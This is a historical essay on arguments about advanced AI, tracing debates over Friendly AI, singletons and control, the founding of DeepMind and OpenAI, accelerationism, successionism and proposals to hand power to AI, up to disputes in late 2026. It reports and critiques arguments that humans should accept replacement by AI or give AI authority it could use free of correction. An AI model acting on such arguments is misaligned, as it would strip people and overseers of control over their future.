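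Eliezer Yudkowsky had no objection to descendants who looked nothing like us and wanted things we couldn't understand. He had once believed the moral of science fiction stories in which narrow-minded people enslave aliens and robots, which is that we should embrace strange minds. But he argued that the wish to embrace them is itself a human value, and that a machine built to maximise paperclips doesn't share it. He concluded that the future would go badly if human values stopped guiding it.

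Hanson was unconvinced. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a reader quotes him asking whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values in the first place. The reader answers that any species that evolves intelligence will look back and approve of the values it happens to have. This removes the appearance of luck, but it supports Hanson as much as Yudkowsky, since our descendants will approve of their values too. Facts about evolution can't settle whose approval counts.

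Yudkowsky's examples all involve one powerful mind with a gap in its values. They are good evidence against trusting such a mind, but weaker evidence against trusting many competing minds that change slowly. He had two other worries about many competing minds. If they could attack each other, they would waste resources on defence and race to seize the rest of the universe, a danger Hanson himself had described in a 1998 paper. Someone could also torture a vast population of captive minds where nobody could intervene. Yudkowsky therefore wanted some rules to hold everywhere, and thought that probably required a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-maker at the top. The singleton alarmed Hanson, chiefly because creating it might require a war.

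The charge of planning a war annoyed Yudkowsky. He had insisted since 2004 that programmers, himself included, should not put their own opinions into the machine. He would have liked a superintelligence that set up better rules for the world and then faded into the background, but he believed he had no right to build that preference in. Hanson thought that even an AI designed to consult everyone would carry out its designers' preference for consulting everyone, and that many people would treat the attempt as an attack. Yudkowsky compared this to calling a man who divides a pie equally just as greedy as one who takes it all. He was right that an equal division is not greedy, but Hanson's point about how other people would react still stands.

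### Would they have swapped strategies?

Both men said what they would do if they were wrong about the facts. Yudkowsky called this a "line of retreat". If he came to believe that a sudden takeoff was impossible, he would turn to human intelligence enhancement, uploading or slower kinds of AI, and promote cryonics more heavily. He would also look for a way to agree on common rules, perhaps with uploads voting on a constitution. Hanson wrote that if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions, "I might well join your coalition". He approved of somebody working on Yudkowsky's plan, but complained that too many people overestimated its importance, as he thought they did with global warming.

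Yudkowsky pressed Hanson on what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson imagined a ring of power on a pedestal with a dozen people standing around it. He said he would grab the ring if he thought someone else was about to take it and use it worse than he would. Then he would think very carefully and ask for advice. Yudkowsky found this evasive, but it shows that Hanson's faith in law and trade depended on nobody being able to seize unlimited power.

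Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore favoured different strategies mostly because their forecasts differed, and their differing values explain the rest. Even if Hanson's forecast had been right, Yudkowsky would still have wanted global rules, and Hanson would still have been calmer about descendants unlike himself.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both hoped to survive through cryonics, so that hope doesn't explain their disagreement. On 12 December, in the middle of the argument, both published posts urging readers to sign up. Hanson calculated that cryonics was worth the price for someone on a typical American income even with a 5 percent chance of success. Yudkowsky paid $120 a year for membership of the Cryonics Institute and $180 for life insurance. He wrote that most customers wanted everybody to sign up, though he had met one or two who were selfish in the manner of Ayn Rand. Hanson hoped that some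 people alive then would survive as ancients "on the margins of far future worlds", which he thought depended on property rights holding, whereas Yudkowsky's hope depended on somebody building a machine that cared about people.

### Goertzel's objection

By 2010, Ben Goertzel, who had argued about regulation on SL4 in 2003, was advising SIAI and leading his own AI project. A blog post about the project had drawn hostile comments from people influenced by SIAI, and readers wanted to know his position. He replied with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). The "Scary Idea" was that building an advanced AI without a proof of its friendliness would very probably cause an involuntary end to the human race.

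In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that he couldn't find a full argument for the idea in SIAI's writings, so he put one together. Its first premise was that most possible minds would not care about people. The second was that human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy would soon go wrong. The third was that an AI of a certain ability is fairly likely to improve itself too fast for anyone to stop. The conclusion was that an AI that undergoes such a takeoff without a provably friendly design will probably not care about people. Goertzel granted that the reasoning "makes sense, if you accept the premises", but he rejected the premises.

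He pointed out that engineers would design an AI with people in mind and teach it among people, rather than pick a mind at random. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they had changed enormously over history and taken many forms without becoming worthless. He thought a sudden takeoff was unlikely at the level of the first, childlike systems, so researchers would have time to study them. He also doubted that "provably" meant much, because a mathematical proof applies to the real world only through assumptions, and somebody has to judge whether those are reasonable. He agreed that advanced AI carried significant risks, and thought the way to reduce them was to build simple versions and experiment.

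His remark about random minds is a fair answer to the argument as he stated it, but not to the one Yudkowsky had made to Hibbard in 2006, that training examples can fit both the rule the trainers meant and a rule they would hate. An AI raised among people may still learn the wrong rule. Whether anybody would notice in time depends on how fast the takeoff is, which is again a question of fact.

Personal stakes don't separate the two sides here either. In January 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's executive director, opened a published exchange with Goertzel, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), by listing views they shared. Both thought that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology can prevent it, that people could improve themselves by merging with technology, and that humanity was on a risky course.

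### Karnofsky's questions

SIAI was a charity, and many of the donors deciding whether to give it money followed GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had co-founded. When several asked about SIAI, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) gave a tentative first answer. The writer's knowledge of the subject came from two blogs and a conversation with SIAI's president, Michael Vassar.

On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky telephoned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported SIAI. Dario Amodei, then a young scientist and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the record together and added the emails that followed. Tallinn put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what a human mind can.) He said this made him think like someone with a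 terminal disease, who wants to be saved and isn't much interested in improving daily life. When Karnofsky suggested that SIAI should prove itself by producing something it could sell, such as better translation software, Tallinn said this was like demanding that a cure also be useful for something else.

In Bostrom's later comparison with surgery, ageing was the disease and superintelligence the operation. For Tallinn, AI was the disease.

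Tallinn also compared SIAI's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei worried that there might be no bomb, or a bomb of an unfamiliar kind that "the actions we associate with defusing" might set off. Karnofsky imagined people who know nothing about bombs trying to think up tips for a bomb squad that might be on its way, and thought they would do better to work on something else. Tallinn answered that intelligence had already transformed the planet once, so the burden of proof lay with those who thought the work useless. This argument supports worrying about AI, but it is not evidence that SIAI's particular research would help.

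Karnofsky and Tallinn then discussed by email a machine that only reports. Karnofsky compared it to Google Maps, which plans a route but doesn't drive the car. A program that predicted the consequences of different actions could print its predictions without having goals or the power to rewrite itself. Tallinn replied that such a machine would be unstable, since anyone could attach a trivial second program to it, such as one that repeatedly queried it for data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be enormously dangerous, but he was more afraid of a person using it to gain control of the world. He thought research on friendliness would do little to prevent that. Tallinn conceded this but said the research could still help by making it more likely that a friendly AI came first.

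Karnofsky made his criticism public in May 2012 in a LessWrong post, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute". He declined to recommend the institute to donors. He argued that an AI built to maximise a supposedly friendly goal would be extraordinarily dangerous, because a single error in a theory that nobody could test might be fatal. He also argued that SIAI had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts, and a tool, which only informs its user, and that its predicted disaster was less likely than it sounded because it required many things to happen together. He found the organisation unimpressive, with few endorsements from experts and little to show for its money. Muehlhauser accepted much of the complaint about the organisation. Yudkowsky answered the point about tools the following month. He argued that a planning program that dealt with the whole world would predict far more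 consequences than anyone could read, so it would need a model of what people care about just to choose which ones to show them.

Some people who shared SIAI's fears looked for other remedies. In the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a researcher from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that a Friendly AI probably wouldn't be ready in time. He wanted to persuade existing projects to build machines that only answer questions, so that people could experiment with them while there was still time. Another commenter objected that such a machine would be much closer to an unfriendly AI than to a friendly one. The researcher recalled that his colleagues put the overall risk at about 10 to 20 percent after multiplying their estimates for each step, which was lower than the estimates of people at SIAI. His own view of the danger was closer to SIAI's.

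### From building the AI to limiting it

Until 2013 SIAI held, more or less, that it should build Friendly AI itself. Yudkowsky's 2008 list of positions describes what "the good guys" would and would not write into their machine, and he thought a project could keep its progress secret for two years. A reader of that list asked what would happen if an insider threatened to go public unless the team changed the programming. Nobody on the thread proposed a procedure for handling such a threat. Some readers trusted the project to choose people who wouldn't make one, others pointed to the secrecy of Apple and hedge funds, and one thought a programmer who cared enough might kill to prevent a mistake.

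The institute rewrote its bylaws in early 2013, around the time it became MIRI. In a footnote to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser described the new mission statement as a compromise between himself and Yudkowsky. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, advise others and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or a group much like it, creating the AI. Muehlhauser was less confident that this was best and hoped it would not be necessary. He noted that few people thought a non-profit had much chance of being first. But he feared that the world's elites would ignore the problem until only a few decades remained, when it would be too late to develop the mathematics.

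In the same post, Muehlhauser gave an argument that the work might be the best use of a donor's money, in a version suggested by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. It claims that, to a first approximation, humanity's long-term future is all that matters, that this future depends on machine intelligence more than on anything else, and that research on Friendly AI is the most promising way to make machine intelligence go well. Muehlhauser thought the third claim was the most doubtful and the least examined. It is also the only one specific to MIRI, so a donor could accept the other two and fund Hibbard's inspectors or Dai's gifted children instead.

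This was the language of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) explained that both used the same kind of criteria to set priorities. People alive at the time now had almost no place in the argument. A year earlier, MIRI (2014) had written of helping "the vast majority of beings who will ever live", mainly through the design of the first self-improving AIs. It estimated that perhaps fewer than five people in the world were working full time on making such AIs friendly.

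The institute also narrowed its work. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would move from explaining the problem to doing mathematics. MIRI (2014) reported that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed the change that October with Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one of Yudkowsky's colleagues said his reasons differed somewhat from Yudkowsky's. He thought somebody had to start making technical progress because no one else would, and he expected some strategic insights to come only from doing the research.

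Over the next few years, Yudkowsky and MIRI made a bigger change, lowering their aims for the first advanced AI. In articles written around 2015 for Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas, Yudkowsky distinguished a "sovereign", an AI that acts on its own judgement about what is good, from an AI that carries out limited tasks for its operators. He now considered his 2004 design, which would act on what humanity would want, too ambitious for a first attempt. MIRI chose the limited kind in its strategy statement of late 2017. It wanted a careful project to build an AI with only as much ability as it needed to develop some technology that would stop anyone else from destroying the world, so that people would have time to work on the harder questions.

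A limited AI needs to understand human wishes only well enough to do its task without side effects, so its builders would not have to solve ethics first. MIRI had in effect moved partway towards the control camp, since people would choose the task and decide what came afterwards. Karnofsky's fear of a person with a powerful tool applies to this plan more than to the old one. In 2004 Yudkowsky had tried hard to keep the programmers from steering the future. The 2017 plan relied on the programmers, or whoever was in charge of them, to use a decisive technology well.

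Karnofsky also changed his mind, writing in 2016 that he had come to take the risks of AI much more seriously and to think more highly of the people who had raised them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he led, which had grown out of GiveWell, awarded MIRI $3.75 million and promised OpenAI $30 million. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board the same year.

### DeepMind

Several people from this circle decided that the best way to influence AI was to build it. Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about whether friendliness could be solved without a design, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had worked for Goertzel's company Webmind around 2000, and the Canadian branch of SIAI gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral research on machine superintelligence. Some accounts trace his interest to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, but Legg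 has credited a book by Ray Kurzweil, so the talk was at most one of several influences.

The link to DeepMind's first funding is better documented. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, was paying for much of SIAI's work, including the Singularity Summit. *The New York Times* reported in December 2023 that DeepMind's founders got to speak at the 2010 summit because Legg knew Yudkowsky, and that speaking there got them invited to a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel at the party. Hassabis, who had been one of the world's best young chess players, told the newspaper that he had prepared for the meeting for a year. He talked to Thiel about the tension between the bishop and the knight. Thiel's fund invested £1.4 million, and Tallinn also became an early investor.

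None of this shows that Yudkowsky wanted DeepMind to build a superintelligence, or that its founders were following his plan. The introduction at a party did not commit anyone to anything, and DeepMind's method, training neural networks by trial and reward, was much closer to Hibbard's than to Yudkowsky's. But Legg did take the danger seriously. Answering questions on LessWrong in 2011, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He was building it anyway, and Suleyman told the *Times* that he saw no contradiction in this. The newspaper described the founders as believing that their understanding of the risks made them well placed to protect the world, which is how SIAI had reasoned about itself.

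### Page, Musk and OpenAI

Elon Musk met Hassabis through Thiel's fund in 2012 and invested in DeepMind. He later tried to stop Google from buying the company. According to his biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk told Hassabis that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry" (Larry Page, Google's co-founder). Google completed the purchase in 2014.

Musk and Page, who had been close friends, quarrelled over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described a debate between them that he had heard at a party in Napa Valley. Page, whose company owned the leading AI laboratory, made Moravec's old argument that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution. He said the result would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking Page how he could be so sure. Page then accused Musk of being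 "speciesist", meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

Musk told the story in a television interview in April 2023 and said that the remark had been the last straw. The story also appears in his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI. Tegmark's version is the most valuable, since he was present and published it before the lawsuit. Page has not given his own account, so his reasons are known only second-hand. His exact position matters because expecting machines and people to flourish together is different from accepting human extinction.

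The accounts also disagree about the date. Isaacson puts the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, and *The New York Times* puts it at his birthday party in July 2015. The two men may have argued more than once. If the decisive exchange was in 2015, it came too late to have prompted the founding of OpenAI, because emails made public in the lawsuit show that planning was already under way.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it seems like it would be good for someone other than Google to do ..." Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman proposed a laboratory to build the first general AI and use it "for individual empowerment", which he considered the safest version of the future, with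 safety as a "first-class requirement". Musk agreed to all of it. Neither mentioned Page's remark. They announced OpenAI as a non-profit that December.

In May, Altman made the same argument that Yudkowsky had used against den Otter and SIAI had used about itself, that somebody will build it, so it had better be us. Altman had followed the same debates, and in February 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had helped DeepMind get funded. He didn't say how, and he may have enjoyed giving Yudkowsky the credit, since Yudkowsky was by then campaigning against OpenAI's work.

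Rivalry with Google is a recurring subject in the later emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if the company won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was making Hanson's objection to a singleton, while sharing Yudkowsky's belief that there might be one. He was also objecting to who would be in charge, and that objection would apply whether or not Page cared about the human species.

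Musk's quarrel with Page is hard to separate from his rivalry with Google. Musk says that Page's remark made Google's lead seem more dangerous to him. This is plausible, because a person who puts humanity first has more reason to fear a competitor if he believes that its owner does not. The remark explains much less about Altman, who gave a separate and sufficient reason in his first email.

The wish for control is easiest to see in 2017, when OpenAI's leaders decided they needed far more money than a non-profit could raise and discussed forming a company. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control" of it, though he expected this to change quickly. On 20 September two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told him the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, they wrote, but the negotiations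 had shown them that control was extremely important to him. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid a dictatorship and that he feared Hassabis might create one, and argued that it made no sense to set up a company that would let Musk create one himself. The same message questioned Altman's motives and asked why Altman cared so much about being chief executive. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a non-profit.

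## Accelerationists and the case for AI successors, 2022 to 2026

In 2017 OpenAI's founders quarrelled over who would control the first general AI. In 2022 a few people on Twitter argued that no central authority should control it, and that everybody should build AI as fast as possible. They called their view effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on effective altruism, whose supporters were funding much of the research on AI risk.

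### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's manifesto

The best-known accelerationist posted as "Beff Jezos". In December 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In July 2022 he and a co-author using the name bayeslord published "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets". They started from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter with a steady outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that absorb and use up more of it. They saw life, intelligence and markets as products of this tendency, and wanted civilisation to keep growing by capturing more energy. They described this as following the "will of the universe".

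They also wrote that e/acc had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning intelligence need not run on living tissue. Verdon considered himself a post-humanist and thought intelligence would have to move into other materials to reach the stars.

Even if England's hypothesis is right, it describes what matter tends to do and doesn't show what people should do. A forest fire also uses up energy quickly, but nobody concludes from this that we should light more of them. The accelerationists also told readers that nobody could stop the acceleration, which makes it unclear why anyone needed to help.

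Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had co-written an early web browser, reached a much larger audience in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". His list of enemies included the precautionary principle, which Max More had attacked in 2004. He was much more reassuring than Verdon about people. He described technology and markets together as a "techno-capital machine" and wrote, "It serves us." His firm invests in AI companies, so he stands to gain from faster AI development, but that doesn't show he holds the view for the money.

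Andreessen credited the phrase "techno-capital machine" to Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capitalism as a process that would produce machine intelligence and leave humans behind. He listed Land among his "patron saints", along with Beff Jezos, bayeslord, Ray Kurzweil and the economist Friedrich Hayek, but did not list Moravec or More. The name of Verdon's computer-chip company, Extropic, recalls the Extropians, but that is weak evidence that they influenced him.

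### Three reasons for speed

Accelerationists give three separate reasons for going fast, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

Andreessen's charge of murder relies on the good that AI could do for people alive now. Billy Brown made this argument in 1999, and Yudkowsky made it soon afterwards. The argument gives no reason to build a machine that kills the people it was supposed to save, so anyone who makes it must think the danger is small or that waiting would do little to reduce it.

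Distrust of central control was also common among the libertarian Extropians, but Hibbard's inspectors had been only hypothetical. By 2023, accelerationists had actual efforts to regulate AI to resist. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and a movement of researchers and donors was asking governments for limits.

This second reason favours having many builders, which is different from building quickly. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the difference clear in a reply to Andreessen in November 2023. He shared the fear of concentrated power, but wanted people to speed up defensive technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, and to be much more careful with superintelligence. A single fast project could also give its owner the kind of power that a libertarian fears.

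The third reason is that intelligence has value whatever it is made of. Moravec and de Garis's Cosmists had said so in the 1980s, and by 1996 Yudkowsky had concluded from it that AI should be built quickly. Verdon appealed to thermodynamics instead of the moral truth that Yudkowsky had expected superhuman minds to discover. Of the three reasons, only this one could still justify building AI if it were proven that AI would kill everyone, provided that the machines left behind were worth having.

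### Sutton's and Faggella's successors

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has made the best-known recent case that people should accept being replaced by AI. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged his audience to embrace the change and prepare for it, and asked why anyone would want greater beings kept subservient. He drew on earlier writers, quoting Moravec's advice to give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

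Sutton made the argument in four steps on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025. First, no government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. He concluded that power would pass to AIs or augmented humans, and that people could choose whether to take pride in these new beings as their offspring or fear them as strangers.

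The first step is the most open to change. Governments disagree about most things, but they have kept agreements on nuclear testing and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Even if all four steps are right, they establish only that succession will happen at some point, not that it would be good or that it should happen in this century. Accepting that an event is inevitable, such as the sun's eventual destruction of the Earth, gives no one a reason to hasten it.

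Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing company, asks what would make a successor good enough, a question Sutton's argument leaves open. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He says it must be conscious, with a rich inner life. It must also be what biologists call autopoietic, or self-creating, by which he means that it would keep developing new abilities and discovering new kinds of value. He compares life to a flame and humanity to one torch that carries it.

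Faggella is wary of speed because he sets conditions for a worthy successor. He thinks a race between companies and countries is unlikely to produce one, and he has called for international coordination to prevent it. He is a successionist who wants to slow down, unlike Andreessen, an accelerationist who says the machines will serve us. Someone who believes a good successor would matter as much as people should accept a shorter wait for it, but only if the machine would actually be good.

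*Wired* reported in June 2025 that about a hundred people attended a symposium Faggella held on the subject at a San Francisco mansion. Attendance doesn't show agreement, and nobody has measured how common the view is. Teslo wrote in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that the view did not seem popular in San Francisco, though she had overheard people call it acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She also cited Ginevra Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Elon Musk wrote in 2014 that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". This is very different from the position he took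 in his quarrel with Larry Page, although it is unclear from the one-line post whether he expects any people to survive to see that happen.

### Do people have to justify themselves?

Sutton and Moravec ask humanity to judge itself from outside, as one stage in a larger process. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected that demand in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought a person could resist them without finding a flaw in their reasoning, and that the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Damien Sullivan had given a similar answer, "I care", to Yudkowsky in 1996.

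Critics object that a racist could ask the same question about race. The objection works against anyone who thinks loyalty permits mistreating outsiders. It is weaker against people who only decline to give up their own lives and their children's future to a stranger, however gifted. If conscious machines already existed, their interests would count too, and loyalty to humans would not settle how to treat them. But Sutton and Faggella mostly discuss minds that nobody has built yet, and not creating a mind does not wrong it.

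A second reply is that the successors might not experience anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society with astonishing technology but no conscious beings to benefit from it, and called it "a Disneyland without children". A person who values minds for their experiences would see nothing of value in that future. Faggella's first condition is meant to rule this out, but there is no accepted test of whether a machine is conscious. A machine that learned from human writing can describe an inner life whether or not it has one, so his conditions would be hard to apply when someone had to decide.

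Moravec, Minsky and Sutton all compare AI successors to children, a metaphor that also leaves out everyone who didn't choose to build one. Having a child doesn't end other people's lives or take away their vote, but building a successor might do both, and those people might not share the builders' pride in it.

### Torres on the word "successionism"

By autumn 2026, newspapers and magazines were covering successionism. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, thought the coverage missed most of the problem. Torres (2026) objected in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word describes only people who want separately built AIs to displace us. Many others in the industry reject that and want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres argued that this would also end the human species, and counted both groups as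 "pro-extinctionist".

More drew the same distinction in 1999. Torres adds that the two hopes have the same outcome for anyone who stays as they are. Torres accepts that a person can want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace humans, and calls this the coexistence view, but thinks coexistence is totally implausible because ordinary people would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted. Den Otter, who planned to become a superintelligence, had made the same prediction about how superintelligences would regard ordinary people.

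Some of Torres's examples are stronger than others. Sam Altman has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive, and he signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains so that somebody can digitise them later. Like a cryonics contract, this is good evidence of a personal hope, but it is not evidence that he wants other people gone. Torres's evidence on Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a passage about longer lives and uploads, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the human species should die out.

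The case against Yudkowsky is stronger. Torres quotes him asking whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways", which is only a question. But Yudkowsky has also said in an interview that he would ultimately give up humanity if that were the only reliable way to get godlike minds that cared about one another and enjoyed themselves, though he added that this is not the choice we face. He has been willing to give up humanity for successors since 1998, but he now sets conditions on what they must be like.

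Torres groups these people under the acronym TESCREAL, which joins transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, effective altruism and three related movements. In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist who had run the World Transhumanist Association, replied to an earlier version of the argument, calling it a conspiracy theory that lumps together people with very different politics. They also pointed to a long tradition of left-wing thinkers who wanted to improve human bodies. Their objection to the acronym is fair, since de Garis expected these groups to fight a war. But it doesn't refute Torres's main claim, because a democratic transhumanist could also be wrong about whether coexistence would last.

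Scarcity alone doesn't prove that claim, because the Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the sun's light. A civilisation that could capture the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. In 2024, however, Yudkowsky used the same figure to argue that a superintelligence indifferent to people would not give up even that much. Together, the two arguments suggest that ordinary humans' survival depends on whether the new minds care about them, and that this is equally true of AIs and former humans.

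### What handover means

In October 2026, the widely read essayist Scott Alexander defended a different idea, handover, in "Against Against Handover". As Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter article *AI*, Alexander distinguished handover from successionism by whose interests come first. Successionists would let AI rule even at human expense, whereas supporters of handover put human interests first but think that AIs with the right goals might serve those interests better if they were in charge.

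Alexander described several versions. In the one Teslo thinks he prefers, people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned. At that point, Alexander wrote, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". People might ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". *AI 2040*, by a group of AI safety researchers, is a more detailed proposal. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, summarises it as a plan to solve alignment first and then willingly give all power to AIs that have proved trustworthy.

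This view sounds much like early Friendly AI, and the two overlap. For example, the Sysop, an AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 book, would have run the whole solar system. The views differ mainly in where the AI's authority comes from.

| View | Whose interests the AI serves | Who puts it in charge | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI, 2001 and 2004 | Humanity's | A small team of programmers, by building it first | They live under its protection, and in the 2004 design could agree to replace it |
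| Handover | Humanity's | People or governments, after they decide to trust it | They are looked after but no longer in charge |
| Successionism | Its own, or those of intelligence in general | Nobody, if Sutton is right that it is inevitable | They may die out |

Yudkowsky wanted to settle the AI's goals before anyone switched it on, because he expected no second chance. Handover assumes that people will have powerful AIs for some time, test them and remain able to refuse. In principle, this gives the public more of a say. But his 2004 design tied the AI to what living people would want if they knew more, while in Alexander's favoured version the AI would be free to choose. If that AI's goals turned out slightly wrong, people would have given away the power to correct them.

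Neither approach guarantees consent. Yudkowsky's 2004 AI would have estimated people's wishes without asking them. Teslo, a scientist and writer who had recently moved to San Francisco, struggled to see how handover would involve "the consent of most of humanity", or what democracy would mean afterwards. She also doubted that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. Her essay opens with a conversation with a man who builds AI at a large laboratory. He expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he preferred it to everyone dying. Someone with his view accepts handover because of a forecast, and might oppose it if shown an alternative.

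Teslo estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core laboratory jobs. According to Parekh, Teslo had spent her first weeks in the city talking to people in and around the laboratories. He mentions no survey, sample or fixed question, so the figure is best read as an informed newcomer's impression. It also counts both people who welcome handover and people who are resigned to it.

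The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI developers describe as good. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reported that the respondents did not regard these futures as desirable. Torres had made the broader claim that approximately all 8.3 billion people on Earth oppose rule by AI, which no poll of Americans can establish. Torres also wrote that a real attempt to hand power to AI might lead to violence, though milder than the war de Garis expected, and stressed that this was a prediction, not a recommendation.

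### Amodei's denial

The dispute reached the heads of the AI companies on 25 November 2026. Relying on unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She also cited an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

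Amodei replied on X the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Anyone who holds this view would refuse to be governed by an AI even if it governed better.

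Amodei called giving government to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*), but he was more open to AIs that drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more autonomy in such work is often "clearly desirable" and "will save a lot of lives". He would still consider limits on AIs that build the next generation of AIs.

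Most of the earlier remarks that Mills collected fit this distinction. In February Amodei had told *The New York Times* that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", which could describe a self-driving car. A passage in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is harder to reconcile with the distinction. He imagined an economy in which AIs hand out resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". He presented this as one possibility and said that the AIs' judgement could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his previous remarks in the November post.

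Mills had led with a view she reported as common among Anthropic's employees, while his denial described his own view, so both accounts could be accurate. Axios stood by its reporting, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

On 5 December, Connor Williams disputed the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), arguing that Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that he supports handover. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff". Such statements are good evidence about the people who made them and about what is acceptable to say at the company, but weaker evidence about Amodei. They are also not unanimous, since Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has rejected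 handover too.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had come to the opposite conclusion the day before in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). He wrote that the denial matched everything he knew of Amodei's public statements, and he doubted that the slide, which he dated to 2023, had gone through full corporate approval.

Amodei's rivals had taken the same position. Altman had called a gradual handover "a terrible idea" earlier that month, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with one. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. All of them had commercial reasons for their statements, since the public was turning against AI and Anthropic's shares had just gone on sale.

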